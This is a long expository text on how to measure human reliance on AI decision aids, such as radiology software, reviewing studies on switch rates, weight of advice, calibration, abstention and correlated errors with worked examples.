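Someone who moves their threshold will still reject bad advice on an obvious case, while someone who defers to the model at random may accept it. A hospital can find out which its radiologists do by including some obvious cases among the model's errors.

People seem to fall further short of ideal performance when they have better aids. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), people made almost ideal use of an aid that was right 60% of the time, but very inefficient use of aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), by Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 people. Participants fell furthest short of ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task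 was hardest, which is when advice can help most. The researchers conclude that people do not increase their reliance enough as the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the paper's supplement, explains how to find the ideal threshold after each kind of advice. Suppose that someone with a d' of 1.68 always moves their threshold by 0.5 towards the advice, however good the aid is, and that half the cases are positive.

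| Aid is right | Ideal move | Accuracy with the ideal move | Accuracy with a move of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.24 | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| 85% of the time | 1.03 | 88.8% | 86.9% |
| 96% of the time | 1.89 | 96.3% | 89.9% |

The habit lowers this person's score by less than one point with the worst aid. With the best aid, the person scores ten points higher than when working alone, but six points lower than with ideal use, and lower than the aid by itself.

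Following a very good aid means making most of its mistakes, so these findings need not conflict with the evidence that people follow wrong advice too often. In the bottom row of the table, the ideal user is right on only 15% of the cases that the aid gets wrong, while the person who moves by 0.5 is right on 63% of them. A test that counted only the errors people caught would rank the worse decision-maker first. But the ideal user depends on the aid staying 96% accurate and will do very badly if it starts to fail. A hospital that keeps radiologists to catch such failures may therefore reasonably accept somewhat lower average accuracy.

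Participants in the dot experiments spent about 45 minutes on an artificial task, and the researchers generated the aid's errors independently of how each image looked. Real scans that are hard for a person tend to be hard for the model too, so people would have less to gain from ideal use of the aid, and a comparison with the square-root rule would exaggerate their failure. But Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments with facial recognition software and again found that people with the software did worse than the software alone.

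*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people combined their own with an aid's, so an inability to combine two opinions cannot be the whole explanation.

### Separating the person's contribution from the model's

Overall d' has the same weakness as the overall accuracy of aided decisions, because a radiologist who copied every mark would have the same d' as the model. Overall c can also mislead. In the dot experiments, people's thresholds moved down after one kind of advice and up after the other, so the two shifts nearly cancelled out in the average.

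The hospital can learn more by calculating both measures separately for scans the software flagged and scans it did not. A radiologist who copies the software flags all of the scans in the first group, both those with tumours and those without, so d' for that group is zero. For comparison, the hospital again needs unaided readings of the same scans.

Suppose that on the flagged scans, radiologists who cannot see the marks have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, while those who can see them have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 85%. Seeing the marks lowers c from about −0.1 to −1.3, as one would expect after a flag, but it also lowers d' from 1.20 to 0.61. The radiologists who see the marks are therefore contributing less of their own judgement, even if the model has raised their d' across all scans.

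Splitting the results by whether the advice was right makes d' depend partly on how readily people follow advice. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, d' was highest with correct prompts, lower without prompts and lowest with incorrect ones. Anyone who tends to follow prompts will produce this pattern, however well they read the images. Telling right advice from wrong is a separate skill, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to it.

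### When the assumptions fail

The formula for d' assumes that impressions of positive and negative cases vary equally. This is often false. Some tumours are more obvious than others, for example, so impressions of positive cases vary more. When the assumption is false, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in ability.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) found this problem among professional airport screeners. The researchers asked 31 screeners to inspect some bags as they normally would, and to clear others only if they recognised every object as harmless. The analysis covers the 21 who became more willing to reject bags. Some of the prohibited items were familiar from training and others were new.

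| | Normal instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 25% |
| Hit rate, familiar items | 79% | 90% |
| d', familiar items | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| Hit rate, new items | 58% | 71% |
| d', new items | 1.63 | 1.27 |

By d', the screeners had become worse at their job because someone asked them to be careful. They took longer over each bag under the stricter instructions and looked directly at the prohibited items about as often, so a real loss of ability is unlikely. Sterchi and colleagues also calculated a measure that allows for unequal spread:

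d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the impressions from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with prohibited items. With s set to 0.6, as earlier studies suggested, d_a did not change significantly for either kind of item. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, the researchers estimated s at about 0.5, and they recommend reporting d_a with that value alongside d'.

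The choice of measure also affects the worked example at the start of this section. The radiologists' ability to tell cases apart hardly changed with the model when measured by d', going from 1.68 to 1.72, but it rose from 1.60 to 1.90 when measured by d_a with s at 0.5. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to determine which is correct, and a value of s measured on baggage screening may not suit scans.

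If radiologists rate each scan from 1 (certainly healthy) to 5 (certainly a tumour), the hospital can work out, without guessing, the hit and false-alarm rates they would have had by flagging only the 5s, then the 4s and 5s, and so on. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen scan with a tumour higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an area of 50%. Because the area does not depend on where radiologists set their threshold, the hospital must still record their yes-or-no decisions and report the hit and false-alarm rates.

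None of these measures depends on where on the scan the radiologist saw something. A radiologist who flags a scan because of a harmless shadow and overlooks the tumour beside it still scores a hit. Software that circles regions could make this more common by drawing attention to the wrong place, so radiologists in the test should also mark the spot that worries them.

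## Measuring when people follow the model and when they should

The d' and c of a group of radiologists summarise how they read a whole set of scans. They don't show on which scans the software changed a radiologist's mind, or whether the change was an improvement. To find that out, the hospital has to record the radiologist's first judgement, the software's advice and the final decision for every scan.

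### Eight possible outcomes

Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. The table shows how they might turn out for one radiologist who reads 100 scans. The radiologist's first judgement is right on 70 scans and the software is right on 80. Both are right on 60, only the software on 20, only the radiologist on 10, and neither on the remaining 10.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What happened | Scans |
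|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 60 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared wrong answer | 10 |
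| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned a shared wrong answer | 0 |

A switch is harmful when a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and helpful when they give up a wrong answer for right advice. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. This radiologist disagreed with the software on 30 scans and adopted its answer on 20 of them, so the reliance level is 67%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this share the "switch fraction".

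The other 70 scans can't be used to measure reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or just kept their own answer.

Papers name the outcomes differently. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) calls a helpful switch "beneficial over-reliance", while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses "over-reliance" only for harmful switches. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which rows of the table each one counted.

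### One count, several rates

The radiologist made five harmful switches. Depending on the denominator, that is a rate of 5%, 25% or 50%.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches, share of all scans | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Harmful switches, share of scans with wrong advice | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Harmful switches, share of scans where only the radiologist was right at first | 5 of 10 | 50% |
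| Helpful switches, share of scans where only the software was right | 15 of 20 | 75% |

The 5% helps estimate how much harm to expect, provided the test scans resemble normal work. The 50% is a better measure of how well the radiologist resists wrong advice, because a switch can be harmful only if the first judgement was right. A rate based on all scans also counts against skilled people, since someone who was right on 15 of the 20 scans the software got wrong had more right answers to abandon than someone who was right on five. The West Point cadets' two rates of following wrong advice, 3.9% and 8.3%, differed mainly because they had different denominators.

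Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with AI help. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert crossed that line to side with the AI. Of these switches, 29 were helpful and 38 were harmful, meaning that a right estimate became wrong. The 7% that the researchers reported is the harmful switches as a share of all 560 aided estimates.

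The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, not just those in which the experts had been right and the AI was wrong. If 200 estimates were of that kind, the experts gave way in 19% of them, and if 100 were, they gave way in 38%.

Some of the 38 harmful switches may also have had little to do with the AI. An expert who put an image at 26% one week could easily put it at 24% two weeks later without any advice. A second group who made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens.

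The dividing line also affects whether the AI appears to have helped overall. The 67 switches left the experts with nine fewer correct classifications, yet the AI brought their percentages closer to the truth on average. These results can differ because a move from 90% to 50% can remove a large error without crossing the line, while a move from 26% to 24% counts as a switch.

The experts judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches made up 19 of the 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. That may be true, but with only 19 estimates in each condition, the difference of about eight points has a margin of error of about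 12. A countdown on each image also poorly reproduces the time pressure pathologists usually face, which comes from a backlog of cases.

### Why agreement with the model proves little

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the final decision matches the advice. In the example, the radiologist's final decision matches the software's advice on 90 of 100 scans. But the radiologist had already reached the same answer as the software on 70 scans before seeing the advice, so a radiologist who ignored it would still match it 70% of the time.

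Campagner and colleagues propose measuring the change in agreement instead:

influence index = agreement between final decision and AI − agreement between first judgement and AI

They adjust both terms for the agreement chance would produce. If half of all answers are "yes", chance produces 50% agreement. The radiologist's 70% becomes (70 − 50) / 50 = 0.4, the 90% becomes 0.8, and the influence index is 0.4.

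They applied this and other measures to four medical studies in which clinicians judged each case, saw an AI's advice and judged the case again.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Decisions changed | Influence index | Odds of being right, final ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 1.06 |
| Spine X-ray | 7 | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
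| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 1.21 |

Agreement was almost the same in the top two rows, but the orthopaedists changed their minds four times as often as the radiologists and doubled their odds of being right. The radiologists were right on 79% of the knee scans before any advice, and the simulated AI was right on 80%. In a yes-or-no task, two judges that accurate would agree on about 67% of cases even if their errors were unrelated, so the 71% agreement rate is weak evidence that anyone followed the AI.

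The individual figures are less certain than the contrast. The X-ray study had only 12 images. For the MRI study, the paper's breakdown by type of user and type of advice gives influence indices between 0.03 and 0.18, which are hard to reconcile with an overall value of zero. The safest conclusion is that the AI had little influence on the radiologists.

People also sometimes change their minds for reasons other than the advice. The orthopaedists changed their answer in 24% of all decisions. In 19%, they switched to the AI's answer, and in the other 5%, they abandoned an answer that the AI had supported, presumably because they had looked at the image again. They probably made some of the switches to the AI's answer for the same reason.

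Campagner and colleagues also compare rejected right advice with helpful switches, as a ratio of odds. The ratio was 6.94 in the MRI study, so radiologists who were initially wrong kept their answer far more often than they accepted the AI's right one. A similar ratio compares harmful switches with resisted wrong advice. It was highest for the heart traces, at 0.30. The paper calls this high automation bias, although a value below 1 means that people resisted wrong advice more often than they gave in to it.

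The paper argues that these ratios are better than simple shares of the disagreements because their formulas use every case, which should reduce the uncertainty. This advantage is doubtful, because a thousand extra scans on which everybody agreed would increase the total without adding any evidence about how radiologists handle a disagreement.

Another of the paper's measures, "appropriate influence", is meant to show whether people relied on the AI appropriately more often than chance would predict. It was −0.22 in the X-ray study, where decisions improved most. One likely reason is that when the clinician and the AI were both right, the measure counts this as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rose. A clinician who was right and completely confident from the start could not become more confident, so the measure counts that case as a failure.

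A related mistake is to count every error that a person shares with the AI as overreliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, defines overreliance as being wrong when the AI's suggestion is wrong. Among participants who saw the AI's label, tutors had an overreliance score of 66% and people from an online panel 76%. The study also reports an overreliance score for a control group that never saw the AI, which reflects how hard the questions were. Only the difference between the other groups' scores and the control group's can be due to the advice, and that difference was statistically significant.

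### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. It becomes erratic when that gap is small. A pathologist who goes from 40% to 45% after advice of 42% has a weight of 2.5, and if the advice had been 40%, the formula would have divided by zero.

People also sometimes move past the advice or away from it. Researchers often count weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0, which hides these reactions. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

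normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. The table compares the two measures for a first estimate of 40% and advice of 60%.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.67 |

The normalised weight makes someone who moved away from the advice look like someone who followed it a little. Averaging also hides differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people copy it and the rest ignore it. A tester should therefore plot the individual weights before averaging them.

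Whether a given weight is too high depends on how good the two estimates are. If their errors are unrelated and neither source is consistently too high or too low, the best weight is:

best weight of advice = person's error variance / (person's error variance + model's error variance)

If a pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and a model's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight to give the model's estimate is 225 / (225 + 100), or about 0.69. The pathologist should therefore move about 69% of the way towards it. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. Family doctors who estimated cancer risk with an algorithm moved about 54% of the way. Both would be too little for this pathologist.

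In the pathology experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. They seem to have been selective. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

Some of that contrast would probably have appeared without any advice, because of regression to the mean. The AI was most likely to be closer when an expert's first estimate was unusually bad. Two weeks later, that expert would tend to give a better estimate anyway, and so would seem to have moved towards the AI.

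### How often to follow the model, and on which cases

Counting switches shows what people did with the advice, but judging whether they used it well also requires knowing what the best possible user would have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, provides that standard for tasks in which a person chooses between their own answer and the model's.

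In the example with 100 scans, the best possible user needs some clue about whether the radiologist or the model is right. Suppose the radiologist felt sure on 10 of the 30 disagreements and was right on eight of those, but felt unsure on the other 20 and was right on only two.

The *rational baseline* is the best score someone can get by always following the same source. Following the software gives 80 right answers and following the radiologist gives 70, so the baseline is 80.

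The *rational benchmark* is the best score available to someone who also uses the clue. They keep the radiologist's answer on the 10 sure scans, which gives eight right answers, and take the software's answer on the other 20, which gives 18. With the 60 scans that both got right, the benchmark is 86. Combining the two sources can therefore add at most six right answers to the baseline, and the framework expresses losses as a share of this possible gain:

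reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

The radiologist in the example followed the software on 20 disagreements, as often as the ideal user, but got 80 scans right. A hypothetical colleague also followed it on 20 and got 78 right, so the two average 79. A third radiologist followed it on only 10 disagreements and got 76 right. Someone who follows the software that rarely does best by taking its answer on 10 of the unsure scans. On average, this gives nine right answers on those 10 scans, one on the other unsure scans and eight on the sure ones, bringing the overall total to 78.

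| | Disagreements followed | Actual score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two radiologists | 20 of 30 | 79 | 86 | 0 | 7/6 |
| Third radiologist | 10 of 30 | 76 | 78 | 8/6 | 2/6 |

Both rows are below the baseline, so the three radiologists together would have done better by copying the software. The first two already follow it often enough, so telling them to trust it more would not solve their problem. They need to recognise which scans it gets wrong. The third mainly needs to follow it more often.

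The framework measures losses by the number of right answers missed, so it does not exaggerate unimportant differences in reliance. For example, if the person and the model were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, any level of reliance would give the same expected score. However, the fractions can become very large when the benchmark is barely above the baseline, so a hospital should also report the losses as scans per hundred, such as eight and two.

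Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that help people spot the AI's likely errors would therefore be more useful than ones that lower their trust in general.

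In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Researchers testing complementarity should check for such a small gap before they recruit participants.

When an AI is right most of the time, people can raise their rate of appropriate reliance by following it more often, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people relied appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at judging which advice to follow.

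The benchmark is harder to calculate with real data because no two scans or texts are the same. If an analyst treats each scan or text as a separate kind of case, the ideal user in effect knows every answer in advance. In the example, the benchmark would rise from 86 to 90, the number of scans on which either the radiologist or the software was right. Guo and colleagues used this upper limit for their main results. They then calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions still held.

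Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance ignores the rejection of wrong advice. This is fair for the reliance level alone, but the full framework covers it, because accepting wrong advice despite having good reason to keep one's own answer adds to the discrimination loss.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even the ideal user in the example makes harmful switches. They follow the software on all 20 unsure scans, although the radiologist was right on two. They also reject right advice on two of the 10 sure scans. By the usual measures, this person overrelies on two of the 10 scans where the software was wrong and underrelies on two of the 20 where it was right, yet nobody with the same information could be expected to do better.

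Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person defers whenever the AI can be expected to do better. Fok and Weld consider the outcome-graded definition problematic because it depends on whether the advice turns out to be right, which the person could not have known.

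It would be unfair to discipline a radiologist for abandoning a correct reading in favour of the software's wrong one if the software was right on nine out of ten such scans. The hospital still has to count these harmful switches, though, because a patient whose tumour is missed suffers the same harm however sensible the decision was.

The grade for a strategy also depends on what information we expect people to use. Always deferring to the software looks sensible if all we know is that it scores 80 and the radiologist 70, but careless if we also know that the radiologist is usually right when sure. A radiologist may feel unsure only because they never opened last year's scan. Deferring would then be reasonable given what they had seen, but failing to look is what automation bias means. Guo and colleagues' benchmark in principle includes all the information displayed, but a benchmark based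 only on how sure people felt would miss this failure.

### When nobody records a first judgement

Guo and colleagues' framework requires each person's own answer to each case, because otherwise researchers cannot tell where the person and the model disagreed. Most researchers now collect this answer, and in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people judged before they saw the advice. This first answer may differ from a truly unaided judgement, which would shift both the baseline and the benchmark.

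Many real systems show their advice immediately. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer from the start. The analysis covered seven figures per person, four of them wrong. The researchers measured the shares of wrong figures that people accepted and of right figures that they rejected.

People who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error missed more errors but rejected fewer right figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other traits. The extra work made people more willing to accept the AI's figures, which would have lowered their accuracy if more of the figures had been wrong.

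Because participants did not record their own judgements before seeing the AI's suggestions, these rates cannot show how often they gave up a right answer. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Someone who accepted an error in the reporting rules may have trusted the AI, or might have misread the table in the same way without it. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

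A hospital whose software marks each scan as it opens can get around this by adding a group of radiologists who don't see the marks, much as the copilot study hid some of its suggestions. The comparison gives only the net effect of the marks. Suppose radiologists give the same wrong answer as the software 30% of the time without the marks and 50% of the time with them. The marks might have led 25 in every hundred radiologists to the wrong answer and helped five others avoid it. Separating the two effects would require radiologists' first judgements, made before they see the marks.

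## Measuring confidence, abstention and independence

A radiologist who follows the software on exactly the right scans can still become too confident in the result. They may also stop admitting when a scan is unclear, or start making the same mistakes as colleagues who use the same software. The share of correct decisions may not show these problems, so a test has to measure them separately.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

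Confidence here means the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a person assigns to their own answer being right. People are well calibrated if they are right on 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of, and likewise at other confidence levels. Hospitals depend on calibration whenever a radiologist decides which scans to show a colleague. The figures below are invented.

| | Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers |
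|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| Without the model | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| With the model | 90% | 100 | 80 |

The model raises the radiologist's accuracy from 75% to 80%, but average confidence rises from 75% to 90%. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, rises from zero to ten points. Suppose a colleague has time to reread 50 scans. Without the model, the colleague rereads the 50 scans the radiologist was unsure about, which contain 20 of the 25 errors. With the model, the radiologist no longer marks any scans as unsure, so the colleague picks 50 at random and sees about ten of the 20 errors. About ten errors now go unchecked, compared with five before, although the radiologist makes fewer errors overall.

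The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration in one number:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

A right answer is coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. The radiologist gets five more answers right with the model but scores slightly worse, at 0.170 compared with 0.165 without it.

Testers can also group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of right answers. The groups must be large, because with only ten answers at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated person will typically be off by about ten points through chance. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who says 75% every time and is right 75% of the time doesn't help a colleague decide which scans to check. A test should therefore also compare people's confidence when they are right with their confidence when they are wrong.

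### Confidence in a chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People who could consult it did so on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

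People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Overall confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it.

Some of that extra confidence was justified, since average accuracy with the chatbot was about 51%. Confidence rose by 12 points, while overconfidence rose by about 6, from roughly 20 points to 26. But people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Each additional puzzle with wrong advice lowered the expected score by 5.6 points and confidence by about 1.1 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6).

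In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 450 people rated their confidence after every answer, and each solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 78% | 53% | 25 points |
| Chatbot right | about 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Chatbot wrong | about 82% | 38% | 44 points |

People were about equally confident whether the chatbot was helping or misleading them. A tester who looked only at the average would miss this harm to calibration, because overconfidence averaged over right and wrong advice was about 26 points with the chatbot, almost the same as without it. People's confidence ratings still carried some information, since each additional ten points went with 22% higher odds of being right.

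Shaw and Nave call the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their three experiments, with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. That figure is hard to accept as a measure of scrutiny, because some participants may have thought a puzzle through and reached the same tempting answer themselves. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The difference in accuracy between people working alone (45.8%) and people who had the chatbot when it was wrong (31.5%) is much better evidence, because who had the chatbot and when it was wrong were decided at random.

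### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can often decline to decide. A radiologist can ask for another scan, and a benefits officer can request a missing document. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether AI makes people less likely to abstain. In five experiments, 3,132 people typed answers to six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the language model they used was wrong almost every time.

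The researchers counted blank answers, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as abstentions, but counted a hesitant guess ("green?") as an answer. In three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

| Share of questions on which people abstained | Unpaid, without AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, without AI | Paid, with AI |
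|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| Experiment 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Participants could ask for the AI's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last, which made little difference. Unpaid participants were right on 27.5% of questions without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as supplying answers where people had none. In the second experiment, which also measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI were 30% confident on average and right on 28% of questions, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. Those with AI were 76% confident and right on 10%.

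Payment helped a little in the second experiment, reducing requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raising accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%. It had no clear effect on abstention, perhaps because people read the payment rule only once. In the third experiment, where a reminder appeared with every question, paid participants abstained more often both with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

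These payments also show what abstaining was worth. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds:

loss from a wrong answer / (gain from a right answer + loss from a wrong answer)

When a right answer earns ten cents and a wrong one loses ten, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the last experiment, the averages imply that paid participants lost about 4 cents over six questions without AI and 39 cents with it, whereas they would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" to all six.

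Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments clearly show that people who see an answer may stop abstaining even when abstaining would be better for them. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the fall in abstention cannot reflect sensible delegation, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably have trusted the AI's answers, and had no way to learn during the experiment that they were wrong.

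Questions chosen in this way also cannot show how much harm AI does in ordinary use. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same willingness to copy it would have raised accuracy. The researchers found that several newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, and the hardest question was the only one they all failed. No one has tested whether people abstain as rarely when the advice is usually right. A hospital should therefore test radiologists with a realistic mix of right and wrong advice, and include some scans too blurred for anyone to read, for which "unclear" is the right answer. It should then report both how often radiologists abstained and how accurate they were when they did not, because one figure can improve while the other gets worse.

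### When a second opinion adds less

Where two radiologists read each scan, the hospital relies on the second to catch what the first misses. If each misses 20% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same tumours, both will miss 20%, and the second reading adds nothing. In general:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the joint misses from 4% to 8%, and one of 0.5 triples them to 12%.

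Advice from the same software can make radiologists' errors more correlated even while it helps each radiologist. Suppose the software marks 90% of tumours, and radiologists who use it miss 10% of the marked tumours and 80% of the unmarked ones.

| | Tumours the software marks | Tumours it does not mark | All tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist misses | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Both radiologists miss | 1% | 64% | 7.3% |

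Each radiologist now misses 17% instead of 20%, but together they miss 7.3% instead of 4%. A hospital that scored its radiologists individually would think the software had made screening safer.

The 4% is optimistic because some tumours are hard for everyone to spot, so radiologists' misses overlap even without software. The hospital therefore needs to measure how often two radiologists miss the same tumour, both with and without the software. If several radiologists read every scan in the trial, the hospital needs no further readings and only has to count, for each pair of radiologists, the tumours that both missed.

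The radiologist and the software can also share errors. In the earlier example of 100 scans, they agreed on 70 before the radiologist saw the advice, and both were right on 60 of those, or 86%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been right on about 90% of the scans on which they agreed. A radiologist who takes the software's agreement as independent confirmation will be slightly too sure. Testers can look for this overconfidence by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy on the cases where the model agreed with them.

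*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (November 2026) is about correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Northwestern University, begin with a mathematical model in which a person and an AI each hold a set of clues. The result depends on how many of the AI's clues the person already has, how well the person allows for the overlap, and how much weight they give the AI.

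Suppose a person has ten equally useful clues and is right 80% of the time. An AI has five clues, four of which are the same as the person's. Under the paper's formulas, someone who allowed for the overlap perfectly would be right 80.3% of the time with the AI's help. Someone who added the AI's evidence to their own as if it were all new would be right 79.7% of the time, slightly less than alone. Trusting the AI less would reduce this harm for people who ignore the overlap, but it would also make them miss more of what a strong AI could add.

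Kong and colleagues then reanalysed ChatBench, a 2025 experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer and stated their confidence in it, saw a response from one of two AI models, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
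| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated share of the AI's evidence that people already had | 7% | 13% |

Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI across the two models. Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, described correlation neglect as an echo chamber in Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), but these results show little sign of one. People and AI shared little evidence, and the data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but could not show how much partial neglect there was. The clearest finding was that people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight.

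Even that figure may understate how well people did, because the ideal weight assumes they knew how often the AI had answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, which they could not see. Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule meant to improve the choice between the two answers. It was 2.6 points more accurate than people with GPT-4o, but 1.4 points less accurate with the weaker model. Unlike the rule, people could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

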